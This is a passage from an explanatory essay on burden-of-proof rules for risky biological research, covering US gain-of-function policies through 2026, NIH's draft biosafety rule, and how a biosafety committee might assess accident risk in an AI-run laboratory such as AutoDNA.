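Even the mirror-life proposal is unclear about how serious a danger the evidence must rule out. Its supporters have variously asked for evidence against "extraordinary dangers", "unacceptable risks" and "severe risks". An organism could pose a severe but not extraordinary danger, and so pass one of these tests and fail another. Nobody has yet had to choose between them, but somebody should before a laboratory presents data.

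Vague triggers make a precautionary default hard to apply. Turner and Hartzell ask whether a person who uses a little weedkiller in a kitchen garden threatens the environment, and the Wingspread text doesn't settle the question. A laboratory will interpret a phrase like "may pose a significant threat" narrowly when judging its own work, while a nervous committee will interpret it broadly. The 1974 letter was clearer because it listed experiments. A list will miss some hazards and needs regular revision, but readers will usually agree on what it covers. Where possible, triggers should also be technical milestones rather than dates. A 2024 estimate put mirror life a decade away, and faster research would shorten that time, but a mirror genome will be a warning whenever one is made.

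A standard that nobody can meet turns a temporary default into a permanent ban that nobody has had to defend. "No appreciable risk" can have this effect if a regulator takes it to mean a rate so low that no clean record would be long enough to prove it. It is fairer to specify which experiments would count and what results would be good enough. A committee could do this for the bat virus in an afternoon. If the committee can't think of any result that would change its mind, it should call the rule a ban and justify it as one.

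Rules with no set way to end also tend to survive because an official who lifts a restriction will get the blame for any accident that follows, while hardly anyone notices a restriction that has outlived its purpose. A fixed review date helps, especially if the committee has to publish its reasons for renewal. If a review is late, whether the rule lapses should depend on the harm it is meant to prevent. A requirement for extra paperwork can lapse, but a ban on building mirror bacteria should stay in force until the review is complete.

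Precautionary restrictions often burden people whose work is safe. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene travelled to Porton Down, a British military research site, to use a laboratory that met the P4 standard. A rival team in California avoided most of the restrictions by making the gene chemically. Bacteria carrying that gene now make insulin for millions of patients. Turner and Hartzell note that the Wingspread text doesn't specify who should pay for precautions. If applicants always pay, only rich institutions can afford the tests that lift a restriction, whatever the merits of the science. A funder that insists on a default could reasonably pay for those tests.

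For the bat virus, a workable rule might read: "Staff handle any newly isolated virus at level 3 if its closest known relative infects people. The team may ask the committee to lower the level once two independent tests show that the virus doesn't infect human airway cells. The funder pays for the tests. The committee answers within 30 days, gives its reasons in writing, and reviews the rule every two years." This rule is stricter than the Rio Declaration and much milder than a ban. The committee could still lower the level for a dangerous virus, since some viruses infect the gut and not the airways. At the first review, it should consider whether two tests on one kind of cell are enough.

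## How burden-of-proof rules have worked in US pathogen research

Since 2014, the United States has applied a precautionary default to gain-of-function experiments on pathogens. Scientists often run these experiments to learn which natural mutations would be dangerous. The government has issued five versions of the default so far. They differ in which experiments they hold back and in whether researchers can do anything to restart the work.

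| Version | On hold by default | Who had to show what |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 pause | Federal funding for work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease | The government had to design a review process |
| 2017 framework | Health department funding for work on enhanced pandemic pathogens | Researchers had to show a department committee that the benefits justified the risks |
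| May 2024 policy | Federal funding for a wider group of risky experiments | Researchers and their institutions had to identify the risks and plan how to reduce them |
| May 2025 order | Federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research | Nothing a researcher showed could lift the suspension |
| July 2026 policy | The same research outright, and "potential" cases until a review body has seen them | Researchers must show that their work will not become dangerous gain-of-function research |

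### The pause and the review committee

The dispute over transmissible bird flu and a series of safety lapses in government laboratories led to the 2014 pause. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, naming the projects and contracts it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

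Although the rule named specific viruses, people still disagreed about what it covered. In one NIH-funded project, researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology took spike proteins, which help a virus attach to its host's cells, from eight coronaviruses and put them into another bat coronavirus. The modified viruses could infect human cells. Critics later argued that the pause should have applied. Others pointed out that the original virus could also infect human cells, so the change hadn't made it more transmissible, and NIH reportedly decided that the project fell outside the pause. Whether an experiment makes a virus more dangerous depends on what the result is compared with. Gryphon also faced this problem in the risk assessment that NIH commissioned during the pause.

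Funding could resume in December 2017, when NIH's parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), adopted a framework for reviewing such projects. The White House had published guidance for all agencies that January, but only HHS set up a review process under it. The framework covered work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, which is one that someone has made more transmissible or virulent and that is likely to spread uncontrollably and make many people seriously ill. An NIH institute that wanted to fund such a project had to refer it to a department committee, which applied eight criteria. Among other things, the researchers had to show that the potential benefits justified the risks and that they could respond properly to an accident.

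NIH had referred only four projects to the committee by July 2025, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Three became acceptable for funding after changes, and the fourth was not funded. For two of the four, the committee looked for a safer way to answer the same scientific question and found no feasible one.

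Four cases in about seven years could mean that this kind of research is rare or that NIH seldom referred it. Over roughly the same period, NIH supported about 200 to 300 projects a year involving agents and toxins covered by separate federal rules on research that could be misused. But most work with a dangerous pathogen doesn't enhance it, so that figure doesn't show which explanation is right. NIH's procedures also allowed researchers to drop a risky experiment to avoid the review, and some may have done so. Those cases would count in the rule's favour, but the total of four doesn't include them.

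The framework's burden of proof was fairly demanding, but it applied only after the institute that hoped to fund a project had decided to refer it for review. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS develop standard terms for identifying these projects and tell the public more about the review. HHS had done neither by December 2025.

### Replaced before it started

The COVID-19 pandemic renewed the argument over risky research. In May 2024 the White House published a single policy to replace the 2017 guidance and the older rules on misuse, and gave agencies a year to prepare. Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's oversight, gave the policy an A minus, the New York Times reported (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the projects under review.

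The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it, so the policy has no track record. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear which rules applied in the meantime. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to his employer, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, but several other experts thought its wording was so vague that it could cover fairly safe studies.

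The order set a 120-day deadline for the new policy, which fell in early September. Reason (2025) reported that month that the deadline had passed with nothing published. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, called this very disappointing. The policy came more than ten months late.

In the meantime, the order paused dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, its term for work that makes a pathogen or toxin more dangerous and could seriously harm society. NIH announced the pause on 7 May in an *Implementation Update* (2025). A second *Implementation Update* (2025) followed in June. NIH ended its support for DGOF projects in certain foreign countries, suspended the rest and refused to consider exceptions. It gave institutions 12 days to search their own projects for any it had missed.

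In July, Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis research, reported that NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, and had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Twelve of the tuberculosis projects came under the part of the definition that covers drug resistance. According to the group, most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to study how the bacterium resists antibiotics or evades the immune system, and some were trying to weaken it.

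NIH's leaders had overruled their own specialists. Staff at the infectious disease institute had listed the projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they thought did not. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called this narrowing inappropriate and said that its principal deputy director had ordered staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause. In effect, the staff would have paused only the projects they thought met the definition, while the leadership paused any that might. The leadership's rule is defensible for a few weeks while somebody checks the list, but the pause was still in force more than a year later, and because NIH allowed no exceptions, the scientists had no way to show that their projects were harmless.

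### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries the date 20 July, and the White House released it eight days later. It turns the suspension into a ban on federal funding for DGOF research and adds a separate route for borderline projects. Both depend on seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
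2. weakening natural immunity to the agent, or a vaccine's protection against it
3. making it resist useful drugs or other treatments, or helping it escape detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

A project is DGOF research if it could have "significant negative societal consequences" and it seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk" of achieving one of these outcomes. Federal agencies may not fund DGOF research. A project is potential DGOF research if it could have the same consequences and "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes. An agency may fund it only after a review to make sure it isn't DGOF research. The policy also bans federal funding for life sciences research involving countries,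 institutions or people of concern, and it requires agencies to check the quality of oversight in other countries before funding risky work there.

The older rules on misuse covered only 15 listed agents and toxins, while the new definition covers any microorganism, toxin or infectious material that can harm a living thing. This change closes a gap, because nobody can list a virus before it is discovered. It also makes every federally funded biologist responsible for deciding whether the rule applies.

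### How a project gets approved

Suppose the team with the bat virus applies for federal money to grow it in human cells and develop a diagnostic test. The team doesn't want to change the virus, but a virus that multiplies in human cells for long enough may adapt to them, which could count as the fifth outcome.

The lead scientist must first decide whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF research, and attest to that in writing. If it might be either, the scientist and a university panel of at least five qualified members write an initial risk-benefit analysis before applying. A designated university official certifies the application. If the agency is considering the project for funding, the scientist and the panel add a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan.

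The plan has to explain how the team will keep the project from becoming DGOF research. For the bat virus, the team might sequence its cultures every week and destroy any that show signs of adapting to human cells. Stronger containment alone would not be enough, because the policy restricts what the team may create, no matter how securely the team could store it.

The papers then go to a single review body that serves every agency. It should reply within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 for expedited cases, such as research needed in a declared health emergency. Its members cover fields from microbiology and biosafety to ethics and law enforcement, and must have no conflicts of interest. The policy calls the body an independent third party, but federal agencies set it up, federal officials sit on it, and the funding agency makes the final decision. The Washington Examiner commentary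 *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments* argues that an independent commission should have the final say over such grants, and supports a bipartisan Senate bill, the Risky Research Review Act, as a way to do this.

If the project goes ahead, the university panel checks it at least once a year, and the team has to stop if the risk increases. If the work may have become DGOF research, the scientist has to tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to recognise and report this, both the scientist and the university can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Funding agreements must also state that compliance is material to the government's payments, so a false attestation could lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act.

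A project avoids the review if its team attests that it is in neither category, unless the funding agency disagrees or an auditor checks. The review body may audit up to 25% of these attestations each year, but the policy sets no minimum. Even at 25%, three out of four wrong attestations would go unaudited.

The heavy penalties partly make up for this, but researchers can also incur them for honest mistakes. Because overlooking a dangerous result can lose a researcher five years of funding, while declaring a harmless project means only a few months' delay, many will sensibly declare anything doubtful or avoid the subject altogether. The 2017 framework created the opposite incentive, since a project went ahead if nobody referred it. The new body will probably receive far more than four cases, and if it receives hundreds, it will struggle to meet the 90-day target.

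### How likely is a "substantial risk"?

The policy doesn't define "substantial risk", the term that determines whether the government bans or reviews a project that might produce a listed outcome by accident. The closest guidance is the definition of "has the potential", which requires that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood" and excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. If non-trivial means 1% and substantial means 50%, most projects like the bat virus study go to review. If substantial means 5%, many of them can't get federal money.

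The answer also depends on whether the probability covers a single batch of cells or the whole grant. Suppose the bat virus has a 5% chance of adapting in each batch, and the team plans 20 separate batches. The chance that it adapts in at least one of them is 64%. Two honest scientists could therefore put the same project in different categories.

The policy defines "significant negative societal consequences" mostly with another vague phrase, an event with a "substantially negative outcome" for public health, agriculture, the economy, national security, the environment or a similar system. Its examples are more helpful, and include trade losses for an important farm commodity and a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. But a project only has to be one that "could" have such consequences, and the policy doesn't say how likely they must be. Almost any pathogen that spreads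 between people could cause a surge in admissions if enough went wrong.

For much of the tuberculosis research, the consequences clause probably matters most. A scientist who grows the bacterium with an antibiotic and studies the survivors is arguably seeking drug resistance, whatever "substantial risk" means. The government can't fund the project if an outbreak of the resistant strain could overwhelm hospitals, but the project isn't restricted if other drugs would reliably stop an outbreak.

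A footnote complicates the definition further by calling for a project's contribution to vaccines and treatments to be weighed against its possible harm. Whether an experiment counts as DGOF research might therefore depend on how useful it is, and the policy doesn't specify who makes that judgment.

Agencies could settle much of this in their guidance without choosing a number. They could classify 30 real proposals and publish the categories with their reasons. Before publishing, they could ask 20 biosafety officers to classify the same proposals independently. If the officers disagree about a third of the proposals, the definition isn't clear enough to justify a five-year penalty.

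### AI designs and private money

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it involves designing new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The restrictions apply once researchers propose to make a designed agent that meets the definitions. A team could therefore use federal money to train an AI model to predict which changes would help a flu virus evade immunity, but building a virus with those changes would probably be DGOF research.

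This is a sensible place to draw the line for accidents, because a computer file can't infect anyone. It is less reassuring for misuse, because someone else could build the agent from the design. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. The policy gives the group no stated power to stop a project.

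A computer prediction can still change how the policy applies to lab work. If a model ranks 200 variants of a viral protein by how likely they are to bind to human cells and the team makes the top ten, an expert would see more risk in those ten than in ten chosen at random. As models improve, it will be harder for a team to claim that a dangerous result was unexpected. But the policy mainly restricts changes to the agent, so it has little to do with the ordinary accidents that AI might cause or prevent. If a robot spills an unmodified virus, for example, that falls under other rules.

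The policy largely does not cover privately funded research. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 Gryphon study that estimated that the private sector does about a quarter of US research on human pathogens. An institution that receives federal life sciences money must look for DGOF and potential DGOF research paid for by other sponsors and report it every year, but the policy only encourages the institution to stop it. A company with no federal money has no duties under the policy, although ignoring it could affect the company's eligibility later. A private foundation could therefore pay for an experiment that NIH is barred from funding. According to the policy, stopping all DGOF research would require a new law.

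### The case for the ban and the case against it

In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), ASPR, the preparedness agency within HHS, argues that the policy replaces several complex and subjective rules with one clear standard, holds researchers and institutions accountable, and will restore public trust. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argues that some kinds of research are too risky to pursue.

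Doubts about the benefits support that view. GAO reviewed 18 articles and reports, interviewed eight experts, and found that gain-of-function research has taught scientists a good deal about how pathogens infect people and spread. But it found no broad agreement on how far the research has led directly to vaccines or treatments. Opponents of the research add that safer work, such as developing universal vaccines, could protect people as well. If they are right, the most dangerous experiments come close to meeting Gardiner's conditions for extreme caution, because the country would lose little by refusing them and the worst outcome is a pandemic.

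The accident record is limited evidence of the risk because few laboratories do the riskiest work. Seven of GAO's eight experts identified no illness or outbreak that had definitely resulted from this research. The eighth thought it had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt".

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), the main professional society for microbiologists, supports oversight but not this version. ASM (2026) says the line between DGOF and potential DGOF research is ambiguous, and warns that broad definitions and high penalties will stop research the country needs for future outbreaks. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would prefer to spend money on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic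 Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asks what gap another oversight committee would fill.

Doran's question has a fairly good answer, because the 2017 framework applied only to HHS and let the institutes that wanted to fund the work decide whether to refer it for review. ASM represents scientists whose work the policy restricts, but its complaint about the definitions is justified, and the suspended tuberculosis projects show that a broad reading can halt useful research. The policy's supporters argue more convincingly for outside review than for their claim that the standard is clear. Banning a short list of specified experiments and requiring outside review for the rest would probably keep most of the safety benefit while blocking fewer useful projects.

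### What had taken effect by December 2026

Counting from 20 July, agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance. By early December they appeared to have announced neither, although they may have made progress without publicising it. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance in one place and 180 in another, so they could claim to have until 16 January 2027. Institutions have until the same date to set up their panels.

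The 2025 suspension remains in force until both the review body and the guidance exist. An NIH notice from 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), confirms that paused projects stay paused until NIH has its own requirements in place. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) gave the same account in August. Some scientists may therefore have waited well over a year for a process that would let them defend their projects. The temporary rule has probably stopped more research so far than the permanent one. An expiry date or a right of appeal would have limited the damage from the delay.

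### NIH's draft rule for all biohazards

Most laboratory accidents do not involve gain-of-function research, and a separate NIH proposal is more relevant to them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, contains a draft biosafety policy that would replace the NIH Guidelines, the rules that followed the Asilomar meeting.

The current Guidelines apply to research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. They can cover a laboratory that adds a gene to a fairly harmless microbe, but not one that grows unmodified *Brucella*. The draft would cover genetically modified organisms other than plants, unmodified agents that cause human disease, toxins, and prions (infectious proteins) when the work poses a known or potential risk to human health. It would apply to all such laboratory research at any institution that receives NIH money, even if someone else pays for the project.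 In this respect it reaches further than the DGOF ban.

In return, NIH promises less red tape for low-risk work. The federal government, the institution or the investigator would oversee research, depending on its risk. According to NIH's comparison of the draft with the current rules (NIH, 2026), institutions now register their biosafety committees and update NIH every year. Under the draft, they would instead give NIH a written assurance of compliance, which would last four years once NIH approved it.

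The changes to incident reporting could be the most useful part. Institutions would have to use a standard form to report every confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection, any release that might endanger the community, and any incident at biosafety level 3 or 4. For the first time, NIH would routinely receive reports of infections with unmodified pathogens from all the institutions it funds. With little extra effort, NIH could turn those reports into infection rates by asking each institution to estimate, in its four-year assurance, how many hours its staff spend at each biosafety level.

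Comments closed on 19 October, and the final policy would take effect six months after publication, so it can't apply before mid-2027.

The draft's definition of a biohazard also has a gap. It includes unmodified agents "that cause disease in humans", but nobody knows whether the bat virus does. A team growing the unmodified virus could therefore argue that the policy doesn't apply, even though the possible danger to people is the reason for caution. NIH asked for comments on inadvertent gaps, and it could close this one by adding any agent whose closest known relative infects people.

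## Applying the methods to a laboratory that uses AI

A laboratory that runs 1,000 experiments a year on live material that can infect people might buy robots, connect them to an AI system that plans the work, and run 20,000 experiments the following year. If an incident, meaning that live material reaches a person or leaves the building, happens once in 100,000 experiments, the expected number of incidents rises from 0.01 to 0.2 a year. If automation halves the rate per experiment, the expected number is 0.1 a year, still ten times the original, and the chance of at least one incident over five years rises from 5% to 39%.

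These figures are illustrative, and the yearly comparison can mislead. If the laboratory needs 20,000 experiments to answer its question, the old methods would take 20 years and produce an expected 0.2 incidents in total. The automated laboratory would finish in one year, with 0.1 expected incidents. AI increases the laboratory's total risk only if the laboratory runs more experiments than it otherwise would. It probably will, because few laboratories leave expensive machines idle.

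### How AI could change the risk

There is good evidence that AI can increase the number of experiments. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a system that tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months. The system connected an OpenAI language model to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, and *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that it cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. But the reactions used the contents of broken-up cells, so they contained no living organisms that could infect anyone. A committee should therefore ask how many of the extra experiments involve hazardous material before it considers the total.

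More experiments could leave less time to review each one. In the imaginary laboratory, a safety officer who checks every experiment sees four per working day at the old pace and 80 at the new one, so the time for each falls from two hours to six minutes. Reviewing the plan once is enough if the 80 experiments are small variations on it. But if the AI system changes the plan after every result, the officer has only six minutes to review each new version.

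*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers can now generate candidate discoveries faster than they can verify them. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* gives the example of the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in California. Its 2023 paper reported dozens of new materials made in days, and later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new. It is still conjecture that biosafety review will fall behind in the same way. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also cite a study of AI agents in everyday use, in which most ran only a handful of steps before a person intervened.

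The evidence on whether AI helps newcomers do laboratory work is mixed. The novice trial by Hong and colleagues found little benefit from AI in a real laboratory, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an AI system that helped junior researchers edit genes successfully. People with some training may gain more than complete beginners because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Neither finding shows how many people will take up hazardous work without a biosafety officer to call, which is what matters for accidents.

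AI models give mistaken advice, as participants' notebooks from the novice trial showed, but that advice should be compared with what the person would have done without it. On one test of specialised laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, while virologists working within their own specialities managed 22.1%. A technician who follows that model will often be wrong, though perhaps less often than one who asks a colleague. Newer models probably do better. Nobody has yet traced a published laboratory infection to a model's advice, so the link between wrong answers and infections is conjecture.

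AI can also design organisms whose properties nobody has measured. Researchers used AI models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs produced working viruses. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, no published study has done the same for a new human pathogen. An accident could happen if a team tested a design for the property it wanted, such as stability, without checking whether other properties had changed. This is plausible because a single change to a virus can have several effects, but there is no example yet of an AI design unexpectedly harming someone.

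Automation should remove some human errors, such as needle injuries. Robots already grow cells about as successfully as people do, and one system can detect some of its own procedural errors. Other errors may become harder to see. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the problems that biological experiments face. A mix-up usually just spoils the data, but it becomes a safety problem if a tube of live material is labeled as inactivated. Something like this happened in the CDC incidents, which did not involve robots.

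### What AutoDNA did and where people stepped in

A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published the most detailed example of an AI-run biology laboratory, a system called AutoDNA, in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. A user types a request in ordinary language. One AI agent plans the experiment and hands parts of the job to other agents, which search the literature, check the stock of reagents, write code and run the instruments. After each result, the agents decide whether to try an improved version.

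*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains how the agents control many different machines. One agent reads each instrument's manual and defines a few simple actions for operating the instrument. For a thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, the actions are "set the temperature" and "start". The agents can then combine these actions without dealing with the machines' inner workings.

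In the longest demonstration, AutoDNA encoded a short digital message in 78 strands of DNA, stored them, read them back and recovered the message exactly. This took 11,382 hardware steps over about 203.5 hours, according to 新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026). The 2025 version took 9,365 steps and 162.9 hours. AutoDNA also matched human experts' published yield for one method of making DNA, tested samples for African swine fever virus and identified a cancer mutation in a patient's sample.

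During the long run, people mainly removed waste and restocked supplies when the system prompted them. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, adds that people had built and configured the laboratory and prepared the reagents. They also dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results.

This division of labour matters for biosafety. If AutoDNA handled live pathogens, removing waste and repairing jammed equipment would be among the most dangerous jobs in the building. Automation would take over the routine handling and leave staff with tasks that expose them to spills. Those tasks would also come up irregularly, so staff would get less practice at them.

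AutoDNA's software catches mistakes. In the 2025 version, an agent detected that its own code had left out a liquid transfer, which would have led the machine to heat and measure empty wells. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) describes program checks and continuous tracking of instrument status. The system first runs new code in a simulation that tracks liquid volumes and equipment positions. In one case, the simulation caught an attempt to take a reading before the sample container was in the instrument.

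These checks show only whether an experiment will run, so an experiment that should not be run can still pass them. In a commentary that Turner quotes, the Stanford researcher James Zou makes this point about misuse and recommends screening proposed experiments before they start. The point also applies to accidents, because code can move every drop to the right place in a room with too little containment.

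Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, questioned whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight, since nobody can keep track of an experiment once it is under way. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, replied that the laboratory would need its own biosafety and biosecurity plan, including points at which a person has to authorise the next step and a way to monitor and pause experiments. That reply is reasonable, but the published demonstrations didn't test these safeguards.

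AutoDNA is strong evidence that AI agents can run long molecular experiments with little help, but very weak evidence about infections, because the demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA work and did not manipulate cells or animals.

### The case for more attention to accidents

Atlantic Council's *It’s not just misuse* (2026), published in October, argues that accidental releases are already a serious vulnerability as AI-enabled biological research expands. GovAI had developed a similar argument in August. It points to the long record of laboratory accidents and to the newcomers AI may bring to the margins of the usual safety rules, whom it calls "grey zone" actors because their intentions are harmless or unclear. It makes four main proposals:

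1. Developers of AI models with high-risk biological abilities should require users to show a biosafety certificate or similar assurance before granting access.
2. A central registry should collect incidents and near misses in AI-enabled biology, using a shared set of categories.
3. Insurers, grant-makers and investors should check biosafety before they commit money.
4. Self-driving laboratories should have physical containment standards, including stop conditions.

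The accident record doesn't show AI making anything worse. The known infections and escapes mostly come from ordinary laboratories, and automation might prevent many of them. GovAI says only that AI "may" raise the total risk. The evidence therefore doesn't support confident forecasts, but that isn't an objection to the registry, which is the best way to find out whether AI raises the risk.

A second objection is that spending on accident prevention could leave less money for preventing a deliberate attack, which could kill far more people. GovAI replies that the two efforts overlap. Training records and inventories, for example, help to prevent accidents and make unauthorised work easier to notice. GovAI also accepts that biosafety cannot replace specific defences against the worst attacks. The overlap is weaker for measures such as drain inspections and respirator fitting than for inventories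 and access controls, so a funder with a fixed budget still has to choose between preventing accidents and preventing attacks.

The proposals fit the grey zone least well, and this is their most serious difficulty. Certificates and grant conditions reach only people who apply for certificates or grants. Somebody who works alone with free software and their own money may never apply for either.

### Can a number settle the case?

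In the imaginary laboratory, the biosafety committee is considering an extra safeguard, an automatic cycle that would decontaminate the inside of the robot's sealed enclosure before anyone opens it. The cycle would cost $50,000 a year, including lost working time, and prevent half of the incidents. The material can infect a worker but doesn't spread from person to person, and each incident costs $200,000.

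The safeguard pays for itself if it prevents 0.25 incidents a year. It prevents half of incidents, so it breaks even if the laboratory would otherwise have 0.5 incidents a year, or one in 40,000 experiments. The laboratory estimates 0.1 incidents a year, which suggests that the committee can do without the safeguard.

But the laboratory can't have learned its accident rate from experience. At 1,000 experiments a year, it would expect one incident per century. Suppose it has gone ten years without an incident. By the 3/*N* rule, 10,000 experiments without an incident are consistent with a rate as high as one in about 3,300, or six incidents a year at the new pace. The credible range therefore runs from 0.1 to 6 incidents a year. Break-even falls within that range, so the estimate does not settle the question.

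The result changes if the material can spread between people. Suppose one incident in 10,000 starts an outbreak costing $10 billion. That adds $1 million to the expected cost of each incident, and break-even falls to about 0.08 incidents a year. Even the laboratory's own estimate is then above break-even, so the committee should require the safeguard at once. If the chance of an outbreak were one in 100,000, break-even would be about 0.33 and the committee would be unsure again.

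The university's risk analyst could do this calculation in an afternoon, and the committee should check it. The calculation shows only whether the safeguard is worth buying. Whether to allow work at this scale with a pathogen that spreads is a larger question that depends on more than the cost of one piece of equipment.

### What to ask the experts

For the material that doesn't spread, the committee could wait for better data, but it should look for an earlier step in the accident that happens more often, because waiting for enough data on incidents would take too long. Showing that the incident rate is below one in 40,000 would take 120,000 experiments without an incident. The new laboratory needs six years to run that many, compared with 120 years for the old one.

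Leaks inside the machine are a good candidate. The laboratory can fill its tubes with harmless coloured liquid, run the robots at full speed and count the leaks. It then needs to know how often a leak would reach a person, and that is a question for experts:

"If coloured liquid leaks inside the enclosure 100 times and staff respond as they normally do, how many times will the colour appear on somebody's skin or everyday clothes?"

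An analyst from outside the laboratory should run the elicitation, and the funder should pay for it. Five experts would be enough, including an engineer who repairs these robots, a biosafety officer from another automated laboratory and someone whose job is clearing jams. They would also answer seed questions drawn from equipment logs.

The panel's answer determines how long the test has to be. If *f* is the largest credible share of leaks that reach a person, the number of leak-free runs needed is

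*N* = 3 × 40,000 × *f*

If the top of the panel's range is 10 leaks in 100, the laboratory needs 12,000 clean runs, or about seven months of work. If the top is 30 in 100, the laboratory needs 36,000 clean runs, which would take nearly two years, and buying the safeguard would make more sense than testing. A single leak would raise the requirement in the first case from 12,000 runs to about 19,000.

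This method covers only incidents that begin with a leak inside the enclosure. If live material can get out in some other way, even a perfect test would reveal nothing about it. The committee needs scenarios to find those other ways.

### Two scenarios

In the first scenario, the machine jams overnight. The next morning, the control screen lists the run as finished and the material as inactivated. A technician believes it, opens the enclosure and clears the jam by hand.

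Most of these steps have precedents. AutoDNA had equipment failures that needed human help, and CDC staff wrongly believed that dangerous samples were safe. The false message on the screen is an assumption. The biosafety officer can test it with the technicians who clear jams, by interrupting a harmless run halfway and checking what the screen displays. If it displays the program's intended steps rather than sensor measurements, the committee should insist on the decontamination cycle and a door that stays locked until a sensor confirms that the cycle has worked. The committee should require both regardless of the break-even result, because that calculation was based on the assumption that staff usually know what they are handling.

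The second scenario is based on one of AutoDNA's most useful features. When two experiments needed the same heater, the software rewrote one experiment's code to use a thermal cycler, which could do the same job. This saved time and did no harm. In the imaginary laboratory, the second instrument might do the same job but stand outside the sealed enclosure. The software would compare what the instruments can do, and containment might not appear in their descriptions.

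The rerouting has happened, but the unsuitable second instrument is an assumption. The consequences could be larger than for a human mistake, because a technician who carried a tube to the wrong bench might notice by the second or third tube, while a robot could repeat the move for a whole batch of 200. An engineer from the manufacturer and the biosafety officer could check the assumption by listing every instrument the robot arm can reach. If all of them are inside the enclosure, the committee can drop the scenario without estimating its probability.

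### One claim for the safety case

Suppose two of the instruments turn out to be outside the approved containment. The laboratory then has to support a claim such as "The control software cannot send live material to an instrument outside the approved containment." The laboratory's engineers should write this part of the safety case, and somebody who did not build or buy the system should try to find flaws in it.

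The engineers' evidence is that the software has a list of approved instruments for each material and that it refused every forbidden move in 300 tests. The tests are useful, but their results are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. At that rate, if the planning agents propose 20 forbidden moves a year, one might succeed every five years. A metal stop that keeps the robot arm from reaching the two instruments would be better evidence, because it would work even if the list were wrong.

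The reviewer then raises the defeater that the laboratory replaces its AI model every few months, and the tests apply only to the old one. This could make the whole approach unworkable, since a seven-month test would often take longer than the laboratory keeps the model. The laboratory can address this by separating the tests that depend on the model from those that don't. Leaks depend mainly on pumps, seals and tubes, so the 12,000 runs should remain valid as long as the new model doesn't make the robots move in very different ways. The laboratory does have to repeat the 300 forbidden moves after each update, but it can run those in simulation overnight. With the metal stop in place, the committee could accept the claim for any model.

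If a single forbidden move succeeds, the committee should treat the claim as unsupported and keep live material out of the machine until the engineers have found the cause.

### A default and a stop condition

The committee needs a rule for what the laboratory may do until the evidence is complete. It could read: "The laboratory may run any number of experiments with harmless material. It may run no more than 1,000 a year with live material until it has completed the required leak-free runs and the committee has accepted the claim about approved instruments. The committee will respond within 30 days of receiving the results."

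This rule puts the burden of proof on the laboratory but lets it collect the evidence at full speed. If the first live experiments went badly, fewer people would be at risk. The committee sets the rule, the laboratory runs the tests, and the funder pays for them as part of the grant. Most of the live work is delayed by about seven months. That delay would be hard to justify during an outbreak, so the rule should allow the committee to approve urgent work if the decontamination cycle is installed from the start. The harmless liquid used in the tests must resemble the real material, since thin and thick liquids may leak differently.

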